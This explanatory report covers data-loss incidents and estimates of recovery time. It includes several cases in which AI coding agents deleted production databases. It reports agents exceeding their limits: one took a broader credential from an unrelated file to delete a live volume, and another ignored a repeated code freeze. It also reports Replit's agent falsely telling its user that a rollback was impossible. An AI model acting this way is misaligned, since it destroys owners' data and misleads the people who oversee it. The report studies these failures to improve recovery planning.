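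Most of the increase came from FUSION, which had lost 13.17 terabytes because the technician had deleted a storage policy in January. Nobody noticed the loss for about seven months, until Commvault checked the city's other servers in August.

The rest of the difference seems to come from how the data was counted. Kirkland & Ellis found that the K Drive had lost 10.77 terabytes, of which the city recovered 3.26. That leaves 7.51 terabytes unrecovered, the same as in the city's first account, but the city's figures for deleted and recovered data were both 11.23 terabytes higher. The city had probably counted 11.23 terabytes as deleted and then recovered when they had never gone missing. Its first account implied that it had recovered two-thirds of the data, but the true share was about 14%.

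### Prosecutors find out in August

On 9 April Commvault told the IT department that much of the data appeared unrecoverable. Ten days later the police chief sent officers instructions for "restoring" missing files. Several police witnesses told the investigators they had thought the files were only temporarily unavailable.

A prosecutor learned of the problem on 30 July, when the files for a pending case would not open and a detective said the drive had been corrupted. The IT department told the district attorney's office about the deletion on 6 August, four months after the first reports. The city manager, T.C. Broadnax, wrote in a memo that nobody had meant to delay telling prosecutors and that the city had believed it could recover the data. Senior officials may have believed that, but the IT department had known since April that this was wrong.

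The delay also put the remaining copies at risk. Many officers had duplicates of their evidence on laptops and portable drives. An officer who cleared out a laptop that summer could have deleted the last copy of a file while believing the IT department was about to restore it.

The known effect on prosecutions was small. In one murder case, prosecutors could not quickly confirm that no evidence was missing, so they were not ready for trial and the suspect was released on a personal bond. Defence lawyers in some other cases asked for an independent review of the files, and courts refused most or all of the requests. By early 2022 the police had found nearly every file they had identified as possibly lost. But nobody had looked for most of the files, and some might still matter in an appeal or a later case against the same person.

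In Dallas, much of this was possible because officers had not followed the intended procedure. The K Drive was slow and short of space, so many of them kept evidence elsewhere. The Family Violence Unit, the only one that consistently saved its evidence to the K Drive, was affected most by the deletions.

### Searching for duplicates, case by case

The stubs could no longer fetch any files, but they recorded which files had existed. The city used about 8.5 million stubs to identify 966,018 lost files relating to 17,484 cases. Pixar could not have done this because it had no list of its missing files.

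From August 2021 a team searched the city's email and online storage for duplicates, using case numbers and the names of defendants, victims and officers. It finished 1,081 cases that prosecutors had marked as urgent, then started on the others. By February 2022 it had covered about 36% of all cases and found 4.1 million files that might match a lost one. Anyone who needed a particular file would still have to find it among these.

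The city expected to finish the search in late 2022, at a total cost of $750,000, or about $43 a case. That date looks too optimistic, because about 11,200 cases remained and, at 100 to 200 a week, the team would have needed until at least March 2023. Kirkland & Ellis doubted that the complete search was worth the money, since many of the files might never be needed, and suggested that the city consider stopping early.

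In one case, detectives found that data copied from a phone was missing from FUSION, but police still had the phone, so the detectives obtained a new search warrant and copied the phone again.

### A finished season, five weeks before its premiere

The production company Mastiff makes *The Challenge Sverige*, the Swedish version of an American reality competition, for the broadcaster TV4. It filmed the second season, with 20 contestants, on the island of Gotland, according to Nyheter24's *Komikern Ahmed Berhan byter SVT mot TV4* (2026). On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the edited season was gone. The premiere was due on 22 November, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). A Danish report in *Medie* (Elmelund, 2026) gives 22 September, but that must be a mistake, because it also puts the premiere five weeks away.

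Mastiff still had the raw footage. Mia Lindqvist, TV4's programme director, said the main problem was a failed backup and that the company had to re-edit everything from scratch (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

Editing software normally leaves the footage unaltered and keeps a project file, which lists the parts of each recording to show, their order and the sound that goes with them. The software produces the episodes from this list. Project files are tiny compared with the footage, and if Mastiff had copied them to another system every night, its editors could probably have reproduced most of the season in days. Aftonbladet's sources said that the whole project was gone (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*), which suggests that no such copy existed.

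Reports of the lost work range from weeks of editing to a year's work. Örn's figure of many hundreds of days could fit the lower estimate if it adds up everyone's time, since ten editors working five days a week for eight weeks would put in 400 days in total.

### An AI agent or a person

Unnamed sources told Aftonbladet that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server that held the edit, and that the agent had deleted the season. Tom's Hardware noted that no report explained what the agent was meant to do there. The reports also do not name the agent or quote a command or a log.

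TV4 at first said only that it knew nothing about an AI agent and that Mastiff had reported a technical fault. After the article appeared, Lindqvist told Aftonbladet that the loss was due to the "human factor", not an AI agent acting independently. As Landymore pointed out, this did not rule out AI. An employee could, for example, have told an AI tool to tidy the server without checking what it would remove.

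TV4 later said its investigation had found human error and no involvement of AI, according to Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (19 October 2026). No newer evidence appears to have come out on either side.

TV4's account is better supported, because a named executive gave it and the company had investigated. But TV4 does not seem to have published its findings, and it has a business relationship with Mastiff to protect. Until someone releases the server's log, a count of deletions by AI agents should leave this incident out or mark it as disputed.

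Recovery takes the same work and time whether an agent deleted the season or an employee selected the wrong folder. Mastiff still has its footage but no working backup, so its editors have to cut the season again. A working backup could restore the files no matter who deleted them.

The cause matters while a deletion is still going on, because staff have to know what to stop, and again when the company decides who may delete files in future. A log of the commands can also help staff work out which files are gone, and an agent may leave a more complete log than a person clicking through folders. But even with a perfect log, Mastiff would have only a list of the missing files.

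### What it costs to make the data again

To remake something that was deleted, its owner has to repeat the original work from the last stage that survives. How much work that takes depends mainly on whether the raw material still exists.

| What is lost | Raw material | If the raw material survives | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A television edit | The footage | Editors cut the season again | The company has to film another competition |
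| Simulation results | The program and its input | Researchers run the simulation again | They first have to rewrite the program or reconstruct the input |
| Data copied from a phone | The phone | Police copy it again | They have to look for duplicates or other evidence |
| A recording of a single event | None, once the event is over | – | Only another copy can replace it |

Refilming *The Challenge Sverige* would have produced a different season, because the 20 contestants would have returned to Gotland already knowing who won. Re-editing the old footage takes months at most, and should go faster than the first edit because the editors remember which scenes worked. The new version will not be identical to the first, but viewers never saw that one.

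An owner who cannot protect everything equally should therefore start with whatever nobody could make again. Finished work also needs a backup, since redoing months of editing is expensive, but losing it only causes a delay if the source material survives. Keeping the two on separate systems helps. Mastiff has not said whether its footage survived because it was on another server or because the deletion missed it.

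Other records can sometimes replace the lost data. One business used payment records to reconstruct bookings that an AI agent had deleted. This works for facts that another system also recorded, such as a date or a price, but it would not recover an interview or a photograph of an injury.

Owners also don't have to remake everything. Viewers need every episode of a season, but a police department may never reopen most of its archived files. For an archive like that, it can be cheaper to keep a list of the missing files and search for one when a case requires it, as long as everyone who might need a file knows it is gone.

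## Deletions by AI agents and how the data came back

Reports conflict on whether an AI agent deleted Mastiff's television season. In other cases, the owner or the provider has confirmed that an agent ran the command. In the four best documented of these, the owners recovered all or most of their data. Three of the recoveries relied on a copy that the owner could not see or that the agent had wrongly said was gone.

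### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database, which Railway hosted. The agent was part of the programming tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. About 30 hours later the founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a commentary from gu-log, retells it in detail.

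The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that did not match. According to Crane, it tried to fix this by deleting a disk volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It did not have permission to delete volumes, so it looked for a credential that did, and found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also be used to delete volumes.

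The agent then sent Railway a single request with the token and a volume's identifier. Railway's API, like Atlassian's in 2022, deleted whatever the identifier referred to without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database, and the backups disappeared from PocketOS's account along with it. Crane said the whole deletion took nine seconds.

Crane wrote that customers could not limit a Railway token to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, said that they could already limit one to a single project or environment, but that PocketOS's token covered its whole account and Railway's website had not made the choice clear. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion, but PocketOS presumably needed to manage the domains of its live service too. Apart from a login system for outside apps, Abdelwahab lists no token that could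 do that without also being able to delete the live volume.

Much of the press coverage was about the agent's explanation. When Crane asked for one, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the instructions it had broken, including one against irreversible commands. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* points out that a model generates text like this from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far. The reply is therefore weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. The request itself is not in doubt, because Railway published it and confirmed that its API had carried it out.

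### A weekend on a three-month-old backup

The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Restoring it got the rental companies working again, but all reservations and new customer records since then were missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them.

Crane spent that day helping each company rebuild its bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars, and confirmation emails. No single source had everything. A payment shows who paid and how much, but the rental dates may be only in the calendar and the type of car only in the email.

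Rental companies that had joined PocketOS in the last 90 days had no account in the restored database, though Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected it to take weeks to reconcile the two systems.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, and Cooper replied that it should not have been possible. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover any of the data.

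### The backup Railway had kept

On 27 April Crane posted that Cooper had been in touch and that Railway had recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported. Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS was running again with all its data. Railway keeps off-site copies of its customers' data, which it calls disaster backups, in case a disk or a whole data centre fails. It makes them whether or not the customer has set up any backups. PocketOS evidently had not known about them.

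SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* attributes the recovery to these disaster backups. Abdelwahab implies the same, and adds that the deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups "look unavailable" on Railway's website, so some of those may have survived too. Whether the data came from a disaster backup or an ordinary one, only Railway could access the copy.

Published figures for the recovery time range from an hour to more than two days, because they measure different things.

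- **30 hours.** OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage. The number probably comes from the subtitle of Crane's post, which ETC MD reprinted and which promises "a 30-hour timeline". But Crane wrote the post before the data came back, so 30 hours is roughly when it appeared.
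- **About an hour.** SecureWorld gives this as the time Railway's team took to restore the data. It can't run from the deletion, since Railway had no answer for Crane a day later. It must run from when somebody started the restore.
- **Two to three days.** This is the time from Friday afternoon to Crane's announcement. The uncertainty comes from the announcement's date, which could mean Sunday evening in the United States or any time on Monday.

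If the restore did take an hour, it accounted for about 2% of the wait. Railway has not explained the rest of the delay. Somebody there had to realise that the disaster backups could help a customer in this position, and that may have taken most of the weekend.

Service first resumed from the three-month-old backup, no later than Saturday night. It is less clear when full service returned. The recovered database could not contain the rental companies' weekend bookings, which were in the backup copy they had been using. Someone had to merge the two and remove the bookings that Crane and the rental companies had already rebuilt by hand. Neither company has described this work. Railway has not said how old its own backup was, so "all their data" may leave out the last hours before the deletion.

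### The same command, eleven days earlier

antjanlaban, the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume, had used the same API command on 13 April while trying to repair a database that would not start. The customer's posts do not mention an AI agent.

The customer asked whether Railway had any earlier copy of the disk, even one from its own infrastructure. The employee explained that such deletions were permanent but did not mention disaster backups. About two weeks later, Abdelwahab wrote that Railway made these backups for every customer. If so, it should have had one of this disk.

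Nothing in the forum shows that the data came back. The customer did not answer the employee, and Railway's system later marked the thread as solved because nobody had posted in it. The customer had also opened a duplicate thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), and marked it as solved without receiving a reply. The customer may have found another copy of the data, or may have closed the duplicate because the employee had asked customers not to open them.

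It is unclear why the two customers got different answers. The employee may not have known about the disaster backups, or Railway may have intended them only for its own failures and made an exception for PocketOS. Crane's post was also spreading widely on X and Hacker News, while few people would have seen the forum thread. Railway has not said whether the attention made a difference.

### Tables deleted inside a working database

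In early May 2026 a third customer, who runs a children's science education business in eastern Canada, tried to use the PocketOS case as a precedent. The business had lost its bookings, customer list and financial records to the command DROP SCHEMA CASCADE. In PostgreSQL, a schema is a named group of tables, and this command deletes the schema, everything in it, and anything elsewhere that depends on it. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad does not say who or what ran the command.

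docrocket-mad had no backups on Railway's website and asked the company to check its disaster backups. A forum member, whom the site does not mark as Railway staff, replied that the cases were different. The agent at PocketOS had deleted a volume, which is part of Railway's infrastructure. Here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command from its user, so the same safeguards did not apply.

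The customer, docrocket-mad, accepted this and closed the thread. They had copied the database's files before restarting anything, and were now trying to reconstruct the tables from PostgreSQL's log of changes. The thread ends without a result.

The distinction makes practical sense because Railway manages the volumes, so it can detect when one is missing and replace it with a copy. It does not manage what customers do inside their databases, where an accidental DROP looks the same as an intended one. Staff would also have to extract the lost tables from an old copy, much as Atlassian did with its customers' data.

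A backup of the whole disk from the previous night would still contain the deleted tables, so a willing provider could recover them if it acted soon enough. The reply therefore describes a policy more than a technical limit.

Deleted tables would have to be recovered sooner than a deleted volume. Once a volume is deleted, there is nothing left to back up, so the last good backup remains until the provider discards it. A volume whose tables have been deleted is still running, so the next scheduled backup will save it without them. Recovery then depends on how many older backups the provider keeps, a number Railway has not published for its disaster backups.

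For dropped tables, Railway recommends point-in-time recovery, which customers have to switch on beforehand.

### Three more cases with a known outcome

Three other owners have reported what an agent deleted and what they recovered. Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an app on the programming platform Replit. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. The third, an anonymous developer on Reddit, kept a personal website's database on Supabase, a hosting service.

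| | PocketOS, April 2026 | Lemkin, July 2025 | Grigorev, February 2026 | Supabase user, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access the agent held | Token for the whole Railway account | Live database, also used for development | AWS resources, with permission checks off | Live database and the site's code |
| Time to delete | 9 seconds | Not published | Not published | Within 10 minutes of starting work |
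| What came back | Everything, according to Railway | The deleted records | The database | Most of the content |
| Where it came from | Railway's own backup | Replit's platform, probably its rollback function | A snapshot only AWS could see | Backups and other sources |
| Deletion to data back | 2 to 3 days | Less than a week | About 24 hours | Not published |

The Supabase user counted the ten minutes in the last column from the start of the session, and the agent spent most of that session on other work. The figure is therefore not comparable with PocketOS's nine seconds.

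### Replit and the rollback that the agent ruled out

Lemkin had been working with Replit's agent for nine days when it deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. He had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran destructive commands in response to empty results from some queries. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, later explained that the app had only one database for both its users and the agent's development work.

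Replit lets users roll back a project to earlier saved versions. When Lemkin asked about this, the agent falsely answered that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback would not work. A rollback also reverses changes to the database, according to what appears to be Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack (2025).

Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) wrote that Lemkin recovered it manually. The Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a press interview with Replit's chief executive that credits Replit. Both accounts could be true if Lemkin used a function that Replit provided.

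Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the options. SaaStr's explanation supports the second possibility, since the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback and could not look up what the platform had saved elsewhere. SaaStr wrote that the false answer had nearly prevented the recovery. An owner who believed it might have started re-entering the records or built a new database over the old one.

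Agents can also report a deletion that never happened. In May 2026 a Railway customer asked the company's agent why a database had crashed. The customer wrote in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that the agent had erased the volume, created an empty one and suggested restoring a backup, which the customer did not have. Railway's automated support replied that the customer's screenshots showed both changes as discarded, so Railway had never applied them.

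The people and websites that owners consulted were sometimes wrong too, so the agent's mistake at Replit was not unusual in kind. A Railway employee told antjanlaban that nothing could be done, and for a day and a half Railway's staff could not tell Crane whether they had a copy. But an agent answers immediately and may sound certain, and the owner is likely to ask it first because it is already in the conversation and has just deleted the data.

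### A course site and a snapshot at Amazon

Grigorev published a timeline of the deletion, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in the newsletter alexeyondata, and told the story again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The deletion involved Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed there. The deletion happened in five steps, none of which looked disastrous.

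1. Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the cloud setup that ran the courses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recommended keeping the two apart. Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. The work took place on a new laptop, but the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the cloud account as empty and began creating about a hundred resources instead of five or six. The agent was running without permission checks, so Grigorev could stop it only after it had started.
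3. Grigorev told the agent to delete the duplicates and leave the live resources alone.
4. Meanwhile Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the new one. The list of things to destroy now described the live course platform.
5. The agent suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to remove the remaining duplicates. Grigorev saw this and let it run.

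At about 11pm on 26 February, the command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers. Grigorev was calm at first because AWS made a backup every night at 2am. But AWS had deleted the automatic snapshots along with the database, and Grigorev had not known it would. The AWS event log still listed that morning's backup, but the link to it did not work.

Grigorev's support plan did not allow technical questions, so he upgraded it, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. An engineer replied in about 40 minutes, confirmed that the database and its snapshots were gone, and then found a snapshot on AWS's side that did not appear in Grigorev's account. Support could not restore it directly and passed the request to an internal team. The snapshot appeared in the account the following evening.

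While waiting, Grigorev used Terraform to recreate the servers and network fairly quickly. Terraform's files describe each resource and its connections, so Grigorev did not have to work these out from memory, as UniSuper's staff may have had to for some of their much larger system. By the time the snapshot arrived, only the database was still missing. The snapshot contained the students' homework, and one of its tables had 1,943,200 rows.

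Grigorev wrote that AWS had restored everything. But if the hidden snapshot was the one from 2am, it was 21 hours old when the deletion happened, and any homework students submitted that day would be missing. Grigorev does not mention any missing data. Without the snapshot, he could have tried to rebuild the course that was running at the time, but he would have lost the older courses permanently.

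### A live database in place of a disposable one

Supabase's customer lost data through a feature of Prisma, a tool that programmers use to change the structure of a database. Prisma saves each change as a file called a migration. To plan the next change, older versions replay all the migrations in a spare "shadow" database, which they empty at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma acknowledges in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) that entering a real database's address in the field for the shadow database therefore erases the real one.

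On 28 July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 asked Prisma to compare two versions of a database's structure and mistakenly gave the live database as the shadow database, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair problems by itself.

Prisma dropped all 22 tables and started rebuilding them from an out-of-date folder of migrations. Most tables came back empty, and the two for blog posts and API keys did not come back at all because the old migrations did not describe them. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the site lost its users, reviews and likes, 21 page configurations and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The title comes from the message in which the agent reported the deletion.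 Unlike Replit's agent, this agent stopped work and gave the developer an accurate account of the damage.

Backups contained only part of the deleted data. The developer recovered more from related data and other sources, then had to rebuild parts of the site and refill the database. The entries about software tools were probably the easiest to replace, since they describe products that still exist. Reviews and likes came only from users, so any missing from the backups are probably lost.

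People can make the same mistake without an agent. On 17 July, a Railway customer had also given Prisma a live database as the shadow database, and found all 37 tables intact but empty. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped* (yousefnijim, 2026), the customer writes that "we" did this and does not mention AI. Railway's automated support replied that the company does not recover data lost to "user-initiated actions" and recommended switching on backups in future. The thread closed automatically, with no sign of a recovery.

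Madden argues that deletions like these are failures of the tools more than of the agents, because database tools have long left safety to the user. Prisma has an interest in saying so, since the article advertises a new version without a shadow database. But Prisma is also criticising its own earlier product, and yousefnijim's case supports the argument. Madden cites another agent that was asked to change one field and dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed to the live database.

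Other reports have less detail. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity wrote that its agent had emptied a Supabase database while trying to reset an administrator's password. The user had only a few active clients and was re-creating the data by hand.

Agents have also deleted files on personal computers. AInauten's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and erased it while trying to undo an earlier error. Borecraft's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a larger loss. Neither report gives the amount of data the owner recovered. These owners were less likely than Crane or Grigorev to have a provider that held a spare copy, because files on a laptop's disk exist nowhere else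 unless the owner has backed up or synchronised them.

### Cyera's count of 188 cases

The most quoted total comes from Cyera, which sells data-security software, including a product for controlling AI agents. In May 2026, its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) counted 188 incidents in which AI systems had harmed organisations without an outside attacker. Only 65 were deletions, and these included deletions of source code and cloud resources as well as data. The other incidents included runaway bills, leaked passwords and robotaxis that stopped in traffic.

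Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, the security press and posts by programmers. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases, of which 188 involved no attacker. The method is reasonable for so many records, but they do not report how often the model and the reviewers disagreed, or how they identified duplicate reports of the same incident.

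The article's figures are also inconsistent. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, a total of 218, which is 30 more than the 188 reported. Some incidents may belong to two categories, though the article does not mention this. It also gives 22 incidents of exposed data in one place and apparently 18 in another. It describes all 188 incidents as involving companies' live systems, but one of its examples of deletion is a user's Windows disk, which an agent partly erased while left unattended for 40 minutes.

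Halamish and Tokarev wrote that some of PocketOS's data was permanently lost, although Railway and Crane had announced its recovery a month earlier. The OECD's entry, from the day of Crane's announcement, also records significant data loss. Incident databases tend to collect the first reports, which appear while the owner is still searching for the data, and a later recovery gets less coverage. A count based on these databases will therefore make deletions by agents look more permanent than they are.

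It will also miss many cases. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* acknowledges that the data could include only incidents that were public and dramatic enough to be reported. A company that restores last night's backup has little reason to tell anyone.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, but people may also have become more willing to post about such accidents after the early ones made the news. Nobody has published how many agents have permission to delete live data, so neither the 188 cases nor the 65 deletions can be used to estimate how likely any one agent is to delete something.

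## Estimating recovery time when an AI agent holds the same access

Nine of the twelve owners below got back all or most of their data. Full recovery took them between 10 hours and more than six weeks, counted from the start of the deletion or, for the Sidekick phones, from the failure. An AI agent ran the command in the three cases marked with an asterisk.

| Case | Length of deletion | Time until noticed | First service | Full service | Data never recovered | Surviving copy |
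|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixar, 1998 | Probably minutes | At once | 2 days, on faulty files | Nearly 2 weeks | Several per cent of the files | Home workstation, old tapes, stray files |
| Sidekick, 2009 | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 11 days | Over 6 weeks | Some users' data | Probably the damaged systems |
| GitLab, 2017 | Seconds | 1–2 seconds | 19 hours | 19 hours | Most of 6 hours' database changes | Snapshot made for a test |
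| Dallas police, 2021 | Several days | 6 days; 7 months for one server | – | Never | 20.68 TB | None for most files |
| Kyoto University, 2021 | 43 hours | About 43 hours | Unknown | Unknown | Files of 4 research groups | Second disk system, for 10 other groups |
| Atlassian, 2022 | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 3 days | 12.5 days | Up to 5 minutes' work | Atlassian's own backups |
| Azure DevOps, 2023 | Unknown | 20 minutes | About 10 hours | 10 hours | None | Azure's database backups |
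| UniSuper, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | 8.5 days | 2 weeks | No member data, according to UniSuper | Backups outside the deleted private cloud |
| SaaStr, 2025* | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Under a week | None reported | Replit's saved versions |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026* | Unknown | Soon afterwards | About 24 hours | About 24 hours | None reported | Snapshot that only AWS could see |
| PocketOS, 2026* | 9 seconds | Under 10 minutes | About a day | 2–3 days or more | None, according to Railway | Railway's own backup |
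| Mastiff, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | – | 2027 at the earliest | The finished edit | None, but the footage survived |

The duration of a deletion is a poor predictor of recovery time. GitLab's deletion lasted seconds and recovery took most of a day, while PocketOS's lasted nine seconds and recovery took a weekend. People usually noticed a deletion within 20 minutes if they were using the data. The losses at Kyoto and Dallas took much longer to notice because most of the missing files were old and nobody had opened them recently.

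### What recovery depended on

The closest thing to a requirement for recovery was a copy that the deletion had not reached. Eight of the nine owners who recovered had one. The exception was Microsoft, which seems to have pieced the Sidekick data together from the damaged systems. Dallas, Mastiff and four of Kyoto's research groups had no such copy, so they had to search for duplicates, redo the work or do without the data.

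Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) note in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach. They also tested how much a backup helps by having a script make typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting rows without a filter, in four database programs. Without a backup, 68 of 80 mistakes permanently destroyed protected records, but none did with the minimum backup described in each program's documentation. No data changed between the backup and the mistake, so the test shows that the documented methods work, but not how much data a busy company would lose.

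UniSuper and Atlassian both had good backups but needed about two weeks to recover, and neither had practised a recovery of the kind it faced. Practice probably matters a good deal. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites a Google figure that a good playbook, meaning written instructions for a known kind of incident, cuts the average repair time to about a third. The twelve cases can't be used to check that figure, because no two differ only in how much the staff had practised.

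Surviving identifiers and settings made a clearer difference to recovery time. Most of them survived at Azure DevOps, which was back in 10 hours. Atlassian recovered faster once its engineers reused the old identifiers, and Grigorev used Terraform files to recreate the DataTalks.Club servers fairly quickly.

People also have to check the restored data. Atlassian needed more than 450 support engineers for this, and about a dozen people at Pixar spent a weekend on it.

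Recovery can also depend on luck. At Pixar, GitLab, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the most useful copy was one that the owner had not made as a backup or did not know about. Railway made the PocketOS copy on purpose, but PocketOS had no reason to count on it. A company estimating its own recovery time should leave such copies out.

### Why the amount of data explains little

Pixar's film was about 10 gigabytes and took nearly two weeks to recover. GitLab restored 300 gigabytes in 19 hours, and slow disks caused most of that wait. At 200 megabytes a second, the copy would have taken 25 minutes. At PocketOS, the restore itself was apparently only a small part of the wait.

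The number of separate items staff have to deal with is a better guide to recovery time than the amount of data restored. Atlassian's staff had to deal with 883 sites, UniSuper's with hundreds of virtual machines and Pixar's with 30,000 doubtful files. Azure DevOps had 17 databases, all serving one product. This is only a rough pattern, since Atlassian, UniSuper and Microsoft never published how much data they restored.

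### First assessments were wrong in both directions

Some early statements about data loss were too pessimistic. T-Mobile told Sidekick owners that their data was almost certainly gone, but five days later Microsoft announced that it had recovered most of it. An AWS engineer said that Grigorev's snapshots no longer existed, then found one. Replit's agent said that a rollback would not work, but it did. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its data from the past few months, but Railway later recovered it.

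Others were too optimistic. Pixar's leaders expected to restore the film that night. Dallas sent police officers instructions for restoring files that no longer existed, and the first figures it published greatly overstated how much it had recovered. Atlassian first underestimated its recovery time, saying it could take days, and then overestimated it, saying six days before it finished that recovery could take up to two more weeks.

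The pessimistic statements mostly came from people who could see only some of the copies, and the optimistic ones came from people who assumed a backup was complete before anyone had loaded it. Estimates of either kind are therefore very unreliable if they are made before someone has opened a surviving copy and checked its contents.

### Adding up the parts

A rough estimate is the sum of five parts:

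**Recovery time = noticing + finding a copy + (amount of data ÷ transfer speed) + rebuilding + checking**

In several of the cases, one part of the recovery took most of the time. For PocketOS it was finding a copy, for UniSuper rebuilding, and for Pixar checking. GitLab spent about 16 of its 19 hours transferring data.

The sum can be too high because some of the work can overlap, or too low because the team has to repeat an earlier part if a check fails, as Pixar did.

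Noticing a deletion late can do more harm than the added delay, because some copies expire. ClickHouse, an analytics database, keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds (eight minutes) by default. Kaya and colleagues could restore such tables because they tried within seconds. An owner who noticed after ten minutes would need a backup.

Late discovery also leaves more new work to protect. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. Restoring the saved version always brought back the original text, but it erased anything a colleague had written since. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work if it was in a separate paragraph. If the two edits overlapped, a person had to decide what to keep. A team recovering a database may therefore have to include merging in its time estimate, and merging can take longer than the transfer.

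### An agent deletes 200 customers' databases

Suppose an agent deletes the databases of 200 customers, each of 50 gigabytes, and the backups survive. The team has to copy back 10,000 gigabytes. A single stream of data from the backup storage to the new servers carries 200 megabytes a second, so the copy takes about 14 hours. Four streams take 3.5 hours if the storage and the network can supply them all at full speed. Checking takes one person two hours per customer, so ten people need 40 hours to check all 200. The times for noticing, finding and rebuilding are guesses that a real team would replace with its own.

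| Part | One lane | Four lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Finding a copy | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Transfer | 13.9 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Rebuilding | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Checking | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| **Total** | **60.4 hours** | **50 hours** |

Three extra lanes save about 10 hours out of 60. In practice they would save even less, because staff can start checking as soon as the first databases arrive. One lane delivers about 14 databases an hour, but ten people can check only five an hour. That way, the first customer could be back in under nine hours and the last after about 47. The extra lanes would then save only half an hour, whereas ten more people would save about 19 hours. A second lane would start to matter once nearly 30 people were checking.

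These figures assume that ten people are checking at all times. If the company has only ten people and they work eight-hour days, the checking alone takes five working days. Customers would probably ask to skip the checking, and that might be reasonable for some of them, as long as they know what hasn't been checked.

### When the agent can delete the backups too

Now suppose the agent's credential can also delete the backups, and the agent uses it. There is nothing to transfer, so dividing the amount of data by the transfer speed no longer gives a time. Finding a copy could take an hour or a weekend, or there may be none to find. The outcome depends on what else exists:

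- **The provider holds a copy that customers cannot see.** The company waits for the provider, perhaps for days, then restores and checks as before.
- **Someone exported the data to another company's storage last week.** Restoring takes about as long as in the first example, but all 200 customers lose up to a week's work and may have to re-enter it.
- **No copy exists.** Staff have to piece the records together from payments, emails and calendars. At three working days per customer, ten people would need 12 weeks, and they would not recover everything.

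An average of these outcomes would be useless, because one of them has no end date. The company needs a separate estimate for each outcome and some idea of how likely each is. Nobody seems to have published how often providers hold copies that their customers cannot see.

It is realistic to worry that an agent will delete the backups too. At PocketOS, as George Gerchow put it in IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), "the same API surface that gave the agent its power also held the backups". In tests, Kaya and colleagues gave four small AI models everyday tasks on nine kinds of database, with a backup of the orders table stored beside the live one. With the databases' standard settings, 392 trials ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of these the agent had destroyed only the backup. In most of those 215 trials, the agent was following an instruction to remove everything not on a list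 that omitted the backup. In the other 61, the agent had to free disk space, and the backup was the easiest thing to drop.

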